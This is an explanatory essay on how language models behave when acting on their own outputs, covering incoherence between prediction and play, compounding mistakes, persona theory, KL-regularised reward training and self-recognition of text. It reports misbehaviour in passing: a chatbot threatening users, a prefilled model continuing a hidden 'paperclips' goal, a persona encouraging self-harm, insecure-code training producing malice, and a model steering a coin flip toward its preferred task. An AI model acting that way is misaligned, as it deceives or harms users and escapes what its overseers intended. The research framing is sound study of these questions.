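The model is more likely to play the worse opening because random players who start with a diamond win only one game in four. But the model itself would win every time after a diamond. It is predicting the cards of a player who won, so the next two must be diamonds, and it would play both. Its choice of first card therefore reflects the random players' chances of winning rather than its own. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Training on more records of random games would not fix it, because the model already predicts those games exactly.

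What does help is letting the model play, keeping the games it wins and training it on those. Each round of this changes the probability of a move by a simple rule:

new probability = old probability × P(win after this move) / P(win).

The model now always wins after opening with a diamond and wins half the time after opening with a heart, so its odds of opening with a diamond double each round.

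| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After retraining once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After retraining twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After retraining three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After retraining four times | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, for a class of games, repeated retraining converges to a policy that wins as often as any policy can. The game must have finitely many states and moves and a fixed maximum length, and it must end in either a win or nothing. The player must be able to see the state, and the starting policy must give every move some probability in every state.

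The proof starts with games of one move. After k rounds, the probability of a move is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by P(win | move)^k. If one move wins 90% of the time and another 80%, the odds of the worse move against the better one are multiplied by 8/9 each round and approach zero. For longer games, the proof works backward from the last move. Once later play has settled, the chance of winning after each earlier move is almost fixed, so the same argument applies to that move.

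The theorem assumes perfect learning from unlimited games, and a move absent from the original data can never appear. The theorem also doesn't establish how many rounds are enough.

Retraining the model on records of its own games corrects self-delusion more directly. When the model opens boxes at random, its choices are independent of where the prize is, so it finds the prize half the time and learns from the records to predict 1/2. This works only if the records include what was in the box. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply goes back into a web corpus, later training on that corpus will confirm the model's delusions.

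### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both fixes on small networks. In their first test, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. The first ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change from game to game. They trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed settings, but it also learned that the lock opens soon after a player flips the last few switches, which is true only of players who know the code.

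The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), to measure how far the model's predictions of success were from the true chances. The divergence is zero when two distributions agree, and being certain of an event with probability 1/4 gives ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's divergence was 1.3863 after it learned from the experts, and 0.1773 after further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. The extra training mostly corrected the model's predictions about whether it had succeeded, since its success at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network that learned only from random moves opened the lock in 0.05% of games, so the first model had learned most of what it could do from the expert records.

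The second test used a network trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The network was conditioned on winning and played an opponent who moved at random, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the network moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games, and to 0.83 after a second. The gap between the conditioned and unconditioned models, the paper's measure of incoherence, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that the gap disappears only in the limit, but the experiment shows better play with no overall reduction in incoherence.

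### Mistakes in the context

Neither paper tests a full-sized language model. More recent experiments do, but they study what a model does when its context contains earlier mistakes, which is a slightly different question.

Some loss of accuracy on long tasks is unavoidable. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models do worse than this because their accuracy on each step falls as the task goes on. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words and their values, from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost always right on the first turn, but within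 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

The models might have struggled because the conversation was long or because it contained errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. But even these three became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased.

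Reasoning appeared to solve the problem. When Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may not have used their earlier answers, since the software removes old reasoning from the history and the new reasoning never referred to those answers. The results fit both explanations. However, a non-reasoning model also improved when the researchers gave it only the most recent turns, which supports the second. Removing older turns works for a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier.

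Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check the solutions, and then asked them to solve the problem themselves. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on problems from one competition. The strongest models lost much less. Across four sets of competition problems, one wrong solution changed GPT-5's accuracy by between +1 and −6 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by between 0 and −4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so the smallest of these changes may be noise.

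Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B became steadily less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers, although taking a majority vote among independent answers improved its accuracy. The researchers also trained this model to start afresh whenever it found a mistake in a draft. On the competition problems where its accuracy had fallen to 18%, this training raised it to 41%, still below the 52% it scored without a draft. On another set it gained only two points, and it also became worse at using correct drafts.

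These results suggest that reasoning training helps most when a model can work out the answer without looking back at earlier text. The details of the training matter too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns or in a suggestion from the user, and left them uncorrected. They report performance drops of 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding problems for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had already failed its coding problems once, so the 40% figure describes hard cases. In smaller open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did not fix this. When the researchers added artificial mistakes to the training conversations, the models did 43 to 60% better in bad contexts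 than after ordinary training.

### Whose mistakes?

Almost none of the mistakes in these experiments were ones the tested model had just made. Sinha and colleagues inserted them, Cheng and colleagues mostly took them from a few chosen models, and Nam and colleagues attributed some to the user. But the same mistake in the same place has the same effect on the network regardless of its source, so the experiments are a fair guide to how models respond to their own errors, provided the mistakes tested resemble the ones models make.

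The running total is not quite a case of self-delusion either, because the dictionary and all the words are in the text, so nothing about the right answer is hidden. The hidden variable could instead be how careful the writer is. Suppose nine in ten writers in a corpus make a mistake in 1% of their sums and the rest in 50%. Before any sums appear, a perfect predictor of this corpus assigns a mistake a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. After one mistake, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 85%, and the probability of a mistake in the next sum rises to about 43%. A model that samples from this predictor will make its first mistake by chance and then behave like a careless writer. As in the card game, it would correctly predict how such writers continue, and its prediction would come true because the model itself does the sums.

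This would explain why larger models were no less affected, since they are better at inferring what kind of writer produced the text they are continuing. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but nobody has isolated it. Some of the evidence points to simpler copying. Cheng and colleagues gave models puzzles in which they had to combine four given numbers into an expression equal to 24. After reading a wrong attempt, the models produced expressions closer to it in structure than the ones they produced unaided. A general drop in accuracy would not explain this similarity.

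It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary use. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts at three tests for agents, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like agents compounding their own mistakes. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

### Marking who wrote what

Ortega and colleagues suggest correcting the model by treating a token and its do() version as two separate symbols, so that the text shows who produced each token. The probability of a prize is then 1 after the expert's "box 1" and 1/2 after the model's. With two possible values per token, marking raises the number of possible three-token texts from 2^3 = 8 to 4^3 = 64. The corrected model is still a conditional distribution, now over marked text, so it doesn't need a different kind of machine. Defenders of the deflationary view can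 therefore fairly point out that a next-token predictor can handle the difference between seeing and doing.

It does need different training. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the model's own choice goes into the text, and the expert then reveals which box they would have opened. The training penalises the model if it gave the expert's choice a low probability. The real contents of the box train its predictions about outcomes. The expert must be present while the model plays. Recordings are generally not enough, because once the model opens a box that the recorded expert left shut, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. More recordings don't solve this without some assumption about what the experts knew.

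Chat software already marks which turns belong to the assistant, so models have a label they could learn to use. But in some of Nam and colleagues' tests, wrong answers that carried this label still did harm. Prefilled text also carries the label, although the model didn't write it.

The error disappears if the text reveals the hidden variable. Once a note on the table gives the prize's location, P(prize | θ, a) = P(prize | θ, do(a)), and it makes no difference who chose the box. A less reliable clue removes part of the error. If a clue makes one box 90% likely, a model that chooses boxes in proportion to their probabilities finds the prize with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while predicting success with probability 1. If the clue makes the box 99% likely, the model finds the prize 98% of the time. In the case of the paper by "Maxwell", the error would disappear if the context included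 the title page or if training had taught the model who wrote the paper. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings. It should be worst when a model writes about something it can't determine from the text or its training.

The deflationary view can't remove the difference between predicting an expert's choices and acting. A table with one row for each text, and no mark of who produced it, can't be right for both. The row that ends in "box 1" would have to give a prize a probability of 1 when the expert chose the box and 1/2 when the model did. So it makes no sense to call a model's probabilities accurate without saying who produced the text. The uncorrected model predicts the contents of every box perfectly on new records of the expert's games, but it is wrong half the time in its own games. Testing how well it predicts existing text wouldn't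 reveal this, but letting it open a few boxes would, without any need to examine its activations.

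## Simulated characters and the effect of post-training

A base model has learned from novels, homework, court transcripts and forum arguments, and it can continue any of them. To predict well, it has to continue a page of careless sums as a careless writer would and a proof as a mathematician would. Some researchers conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself is careless or honest, and that people should ask about the character it is currently writing. Post-training complicates this because it pushes the model towards one particular character and may also give it aims that don't belong to any character.

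### A predictor and its characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this view from earlier writing by Janus. They call a base model, together with the software that samples from it, a simulator, and the characters it writes simulacra. The same simulator can write both sides of a quarrel. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, although a character can behave as if it had them.

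Developers can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing a hidden script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue, and the model continues it. But the user's messages also become part of the script and can change the character. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them or claimed to love them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the rejected lover and the AI that turns on people are both stock characters in the training data.

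The simulator doesn't have to settle on one character, just as the chatbot in the earlier example hadn't settled on a number from 1 to 10. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model never chooses an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names something that fits them all. In the same way, the opening of a conversation fits many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. A model can commit to an object by writing it down where the player can't see it, which a current reasoning model could do in its scratchpad.

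Generating a reply several times helps distinguish kinds of falsehood. A model that is making something up will give varied answers. A model that plays an honest character but has outdated information will keep giving the same wrong answer. A deceitful character may also keep giving one listener the same answer, but it has to change its story for the next. In one of the paper's examples, a crooked car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers can catch the dealer, but couldn't use this test to catch a lie that works on every listener.

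The simulator account does not support the deflationary view. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person facing a real threat. If it has access to a bank account, it can send real money while playing the character. Their account also covers only base models, and they say the distinction between simulator and characters may start to break down after fine-tuning.

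### Three meanings of "short-sighted"

Pretraining a language model to predict the next token makes it short-sighted only in the sense that its training does not depend on the consequences of its outputs. The model can still think ahead, and training also rewards its accuracy on later tokens.

Training a model to predict the next token does not discourage thinking ahead. Working out how the opponent will reply helps to predict a strong chess player's next move, so a model that did this would have a lower loss on the next token.

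Pretraining also takes accuracy on later tokens into account. The loss adds up the penalties at every position, and the network's computation at later positions uses the keys and values it computed at earlier ones. Suppose a change to the weights raises the penalty on the fifth token by 0.01, but also makes the network store information there that lowers the penalty on the twentieth by 0.05. The total falls by 0.04, so training favours the change. Training may therefore make a network with limited capacity slightly less accurate on one token in order to improve its accuracy on another.

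Pretraining does not reward a model for steering a text towards an easy continuation, because each document was written before training began and the model's predictions cannot change it. Suppose that half of the documents with a certain opening continue with the days of the week, which are easy to predict, and the other half with random telephone numbers. If the model gives the days of the week a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, half of the documents still continue with telephone numbers. The model's average penalty at that point rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and its later penalties stay the same.

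A model that is blind to consequences in this sense can still write goal-directed text. If it predicts a swindler's emails well, the emails it writes will be persuasive. It learned to write them by predicting what swindlers write, without any feedback on whether its own emails swindled anyone.

This blindness depends on the text being fixed before the model predicts it, which is less true when models train on text that earlier models wrote. The essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds a great way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If the next model has the computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces it. Computations that change what people write could spread this way even if developers never used rewards.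 However, the corpus is still fixed within each training run.

Reward training has a much more direct effect. It scores whole replies, so what the model writes after an early token affects whether that token becomes more likely. If developers rewarded predictable text, the model would learn to write sequences that are easy to predict, such as the days of the week.

### Rewards as reweighting

There is nevertheless a good mathematical argument that reward training changes little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that RLHF typically includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because a model that only maximised the reward could exploit errors in the reward model. Let π0(x) be the reference model's probability of a whole reply x, π(x) the new model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

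Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π0(x)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the reference, and β sets the price of each unit of it. The best possible distribution is

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it takes its lowest value, zero, when π = π*.

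Suppose a base model gives a curt reply with probability 0.9 and a helpful one with probability 0.1. The curt reply earns a reward of 0 and the helpful one earns 1. If β is 0.25, the formula multiplies the helpful reply's probability by exp(4), or about 54.6, and leaves the other unchanged. The resulting weights, 0.9 and 5.46, rescale to probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.86. This mixture scores 0.46 after the penalty is subtracted. The unchanged base model scores 0.10, and a model that always gave the helpful reply would score 0.42.

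| β | Curt reply (reward 0) | Helpful reply (reward 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

At β = 1, for example, multiplying the helpful reply's probability of 0.1 by exp(1) gives 0.27. Rescaling 0.9 and 0.27 to sum to 1 then gives 0.77 and 0.23.

This reweighting has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base model's probabilities act as the prior and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, which favours the helpful reply by about 55 to 1 when β is 0.25. Training would then resemble giving the simulator evidence that a helpful person wrote the reply. The model would still be simulating a character, and developers would only have chosen which one.

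Even if this is right, the trained model may behave very differently from the base model. For example, if β is 0.05 and one reply earns a reward of 1 while every other reply earns 0, that reply's probability can rise from one in a million in the base model to 99.8% after training.

The post-trained model is still a reweighted predictor, but because the reweighting applies to whole replies, the probability of each token also depends on the reward that tends to follow it. In the toy example about 1880, the base model began with "Rutherford" with probability 0.5 and "James" with probability 0.3. Suppose it reaches a correct answer 90% of the time after "Rutherford" and 10% of the time after "James". With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β at 0.25, the odds of "Rutherford" against "James" rise from 5 to 3 to about 13 to 1.

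### Where the formula stops applying

The formula describes the best possible result, which actual training may not reach. If the base model produces a good reply with probability one in a million, and the model writes 16 replies to each question during training, the good reply will almost never appear and so can't be rewarded. This keeps the model closer to the base model than the formula implies. Training can also move the model further from the base than the formula implies, because all replies come from the same weights, and a change that improves one reply may alter others that nobody scored.

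*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers often use a model they have already fine-tuned on example answers as the reference, rather than the base model. Some methods also update the reference during training, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. If training reached the optimum each time, two rounds at β = 0.25 with the reference updated in between would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.125, and the helpful reply would end at 99.7% instead of 86%.

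Many recent projects that train models to reason have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that checking answers with a program removes the worry that a reward model will fail on unfamiliar text, and sets β to zero throughout. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that omit the penalty and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that keep it and also report large improvements. Skywork-OR1 compared training with and without the penalty and found that the penalty held the model so close to the reference that its scores on a mathematics competition stopped rising.

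Other projects keep a very small penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results with β at 0.0001 than at 0.001. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Implementations scale rewards and penalties differently, so these values don't transfer exactly to the formula. If they did, a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a correct reply by about 10^434. These projects are all openly published, and the largest AI companies may do something different.

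Removing the penalty has a different effect from making its weight, β, very small. Suppose two replies are both correct, and the base model gives the one with readable reasoning a probability of 0.08 and the one with garbled reasoning a probability of 0.02. For any β above zero, the optimal model is still four times as likely to give the readable reply. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and β is very small, the optimal distribution is almost the same as the base model's own distribution over correct replies. If β is zero, a model that always gives the garbled reply scores just as well, because the objective no longer rewards staying close to the base model.

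The model may keep those habits anyway, because training starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found little difference in performance. The paper treats this as a sign that the model stayed near its starting point, but the evidence is weak because two models can score the same and write very different replies.

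### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training mostly brings out and refines one of the characters that a model learned to write during pretraining. They call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that writes it. Under their proposal, post-training can also add new abilities, as long as the model still writes the Assistant as a character.

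Under this model, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Researchers trained one language model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the nineteenth century. The explanation is that a person who uses those names is more likely to live in that period. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text that described an assistant called Pangolin as answering in German but contained no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

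Assistants also behave in ways that seem to come from characters in the training data. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

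The persona selection model explains most of this evidence after the fact, which is a weaker test than predicting it would have been. The theory can also accommodate behaviour that seems not to fit it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, replied that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to write a plausible Assistant and failed, as an author might give a character a wrong fact by mistake. That may be true, but if human-like behaviour counts as support for the theory and strange behaviour counts as bad writing, behaviour alone will rarely refute it.

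### The Assistant axis

Measurements inside the network offer a stricter test. In research that Anthropic describes, researchers had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the models' activations. They subtracted the average activations for the other characters from the average for the Assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis. It closely matched the direction along which the characters differed most. Consultants and analysts were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and hermits were at the other.

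The researchers found a very similar axis in the base versions of some of these models, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. This finding supports the claim that post-training draws on characters the model could already write, at least for the broad difference between professional helpers and other characters.

Moving activations along the axis also changes behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant's end, the models became more willing to adopt other identities, and some invented human names and careers. Pushing towards the Assistant's end made them more resistant to 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Because constant pushing could damage a model's abilities, the researchers also tried activation capping, which edits activations only when they leave their normal range. For example, if the normal range were 4 to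 8 and an activation fell to 1, capping would raise it to 4. Capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses without lowering scores on ability tests.

Models also moved along the axis without anyone trying to move them. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant's end while helping with code but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 began to present itself as the user's romantic partner and then encouraged talk of self-harm. Capping prevented this when the researchers replayed the user's messages. The models were only loosely attached to the Assistant character, so knowing how that character would behave is not always enough to predict the system's behavior.

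### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's agency, by which they roughly mean preferring some outcomes, reasoning about how to reach them and acting accordingly. One extreme possibility is that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them, which a popular drawing depicts as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a mask. The opposite extreme is that the network has no aims of its own and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program.

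They also describe a possibility in between, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose a base model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, so the system misleads the user even though neither character is lying.

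The evidence doesn't settle which picture is right. Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and completed the file. This is evidence against the view that the network always pursues its own goals.

But there are exceptions. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user described two tasks, one that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes, and said a coin flip would decide between them. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued the message with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured its preferred outcome, whereas its base model typically gave each side about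 50%.

A pure predictor should give both sides of a fair coin equal probability, and the coin's result appears in the user's message, which post-training does not reward. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or that the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The data fit all three explanations, but they rule out the strictest version of the reweighting argument, in which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor.

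### Imitating a grandmaster and playing to win

Chess illustrates what agency outside a character would involve. Suppose that in some position grandmasters play move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, although A wins 50% of games and B wins 60%. A model that imitates grandmasters plays A 70% of the time, while one trained only to win always plays B. If the imitator learned from players of all strengths, it predicts more blunders after an early one, as with the careless writer's sums. The model trained to win still chooses the move most likely to win from the new position.

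A model trained to imitate players makes moves that reflect those players' aims, as the simulator account describes, but a model trained to win may not have learned from any players. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random weights and became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so any aims their play reflects came from the reward.

A current assistant is first trained to imitate and then trained on rewards, and the reweighting formula covers the whole range from pure imitation to pure reward maximization. If the reward for each move is its chance of winning, the share of move B rises from 30% to 39% when β is 0.25, and to 99.99% when β is 0.01. With β at 0.01, the model is still a reweighted grandmaster under the formula, but in this position it plays almost exactly like a model trained only to win.

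Where real assistants fall on this range depends partly on how much post-training teaches them from scratch, and the studies that Marks and colleagues cite give mixed evidence. In one, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning. Other researchers compared the internal features of base and post-trained models and found that, in one setting, under 1% were new. The new features often concerned behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing requests.

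Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to give models more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any character. They did not find that their account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression rather than a measurement.

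## Whether models recognise their own text

Post-training may also teach a model to treat the Assistant's words differently from everyone else's. If so, the model might write more confidently when continuing its own unfinished reply than when continuing someone else's.

A model can't recognise its own reply by remembering that it wrote it, because its cache holds no record of authorship. It has to judge from the words alone. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this skill "amnesic authorship attribution".

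An ideal judge would compare how likely each possible author was to produce the words. Suppose that a model, asked to think of a food, writes about haggis 1% of the time. Researchers give half of its replies a prefill, an opening that they supply themselves, and their openings are always about haggis. When a reply about haggis turns up, the probability that the researchers began it is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

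If the researchers had picked each food exactly as often as the model does, haggis would have a probability of 0.01 from either source. The answer would then be 0.5, because text alone can't show which source it came from when both are equally likely to produce it.

### The enaction hypothesis

During pretraining, a model's outputs never affect its later inputs, so recognising its own text gives it no advantage. Post-training usually trains only the Assistant's replies, and often selects them by how well they do a task. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) suggest that a model trained this way might stop handling the Assistant as one character among many and begin to produce the Assistant's words as actions that affect its own later inputs. They call this enaction, in contrast to simulation.

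They predict that such a model would respond differently to text it generated itself (on-policy text). It would write with low entropy, because random sampling adds noise to whatever it is trying to do. It would also settle on one plan even when a question allows many good answers.

### Entropy on a model's own replies

G. and Lindsey first had five post-trained models hold conversations on 30 open-ended topics, with a small Qwen model playing the user. All five had lower entropy in the Assistant's turns than in the user's. For the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats can mean that the model gives one token a probability of about 99.7%. At 1.74 nats, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens.

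This comparison changes the author, the chat formatting and the kind of writing at once. A random web page is probably harder to predict than a chatbot's explanation of vaccines, no matter who wrote the explanation. G. and Lindsey report in their summary that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. That ratio probably also reflects more than authorship, because they found almost no effect of authorship in the smallest models when they used a better-controlled test.

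In one such test, five models, including Llama, answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and Llama then read all the answers. The researchers presented each answer as an Assistant turn, as a user turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the Assistant turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same answers.

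To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, the researchers had each of the five models read all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one set had been the easiest for every model, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that set.

The gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. These figures are the best estimate of how much authorship matters by itself, and they are much smaller than the 1.72-nat difference between the two medians for Llama.

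The effect doesn't depend entirely on the Assistant character. When all five models were prompted to act as a pirate or a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written as that character. Llama's entropy was lower when it read a text as the same character that had written it, and lowest when that character was the default Assistant.

### Learning it without practice

G. and Lindsey used published checkpoints from each stage of training of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to see when the effect begins. They compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on other models' answers.

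| Checkpoint | In the Assistant's turn | In a user turn or plain text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Essentially no gap | Essentially no gap |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After training on preferred answers | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Gap widens | Gap widens more |

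The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. G. and Lindsey class both DPO and fine-tuning on examples as off-policy, because the model learns from existing answers instead of generating new ones during training. The effect therefore appeared before OLMo-3 began learning from answers it generated during training.

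The enaction hypothesis does not easily explain this result. If models learn to recognise their own text because doing so helps them act, the skill should appear when training lets them act. G. and Lindsey call the result surprising and suggest instead that training on the Assistant's replies makes a model more confident in the Assistant's turn. The model's own text there consists mostly of tokens it expected, which make it more confident still. Confidence could build up this way even if recognising its own text never helped the model.

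### Surprise and the next prediction

This explanation requires a link between how expected a token was and how uncertain the model is afterwards. G. and Lindsey measured it directly. They gave a model a fixed text, recorded its entropy H, added one token w and recorded the new entropy H′. By trying tokens from 20 different ranks of the model's predictions, from likely to unlikely, they could vary the token while everything before it stayed the same. A token's surprise is S = −ln p(w), and the results roughly followed a straight line:

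(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

The term (S − H)/H is the token's relative excess surprise. If a model samples from its own unaltered distribution, its tokens' average surprise equals H by definition, so this term averages zero and the average relative change in entropy is β.

The toy model's first step can illustrate the formula. Its probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 1.03 nats. The values of a and β are invented for this example, with a = 0.5.

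| Token added | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | Change in entropy if β = 0 | Change in entropy if β = −0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Rutherford" | 0.69 | −0.33 | −16% | −46% |
| "James" | 1.20 | +0.17 | +8% | −22% |
| "The" | 1.61 | +0.56 | +28% | −2% |

The formula describes a tendency over many texts and can be badly wrong about a single token. This happens with "James", after which the toy model's entropy actually falls to 0.33.

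G. and Lindsey found a similar slope a in three settings: the base model reading web text, the post-trained model reading web text, and the post-trained model at the start of a chat reply. The intercept β was near zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in the chat. But the chat measurements all come from the first token of a reply. An opening word may determine more of what follows than a word in the middle of an article does, so β may not stay negative throughout a reply.

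The slope could account for at least part of the gap between a model's own text and other people's. Suppose another writer chose the toy model's three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The toy model's average surprise would increase from 1.03 to 1.30 nats, and the formula would predict a rise in entropy. Sampling at a low temperature has the opposite effect because it favours tokens with low surprise. Even the base model's entropy fell steadily when the researchers sampled from it at low temperatures, but it stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1.

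To test whether the network uses information about surprise, the researchers averaged its activations after tokens of similar surprise and pushed activations in layers 0 to 39 towards one of those averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The researchers could also read the network's own entropy from its activations, but pushing along the entropy direction had almost no effect. Across a range of 0.93 nats, it changed the output entropy in chat by 0.04 nats.

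### A topic before the first word

To test the prediction about plans, G. and Lindsey wrote eight questions with many acceptable answers, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each at a temperature of 1. On all eight questions, the post-trained model chose fewer different topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the answers. They describe this as committing to a topic before the first word. The samples alone show that the topic is predictable in advance, but the model could still be choosing it only when it writes the word that names it, like the chatbot asked for a number from 1 to 10.

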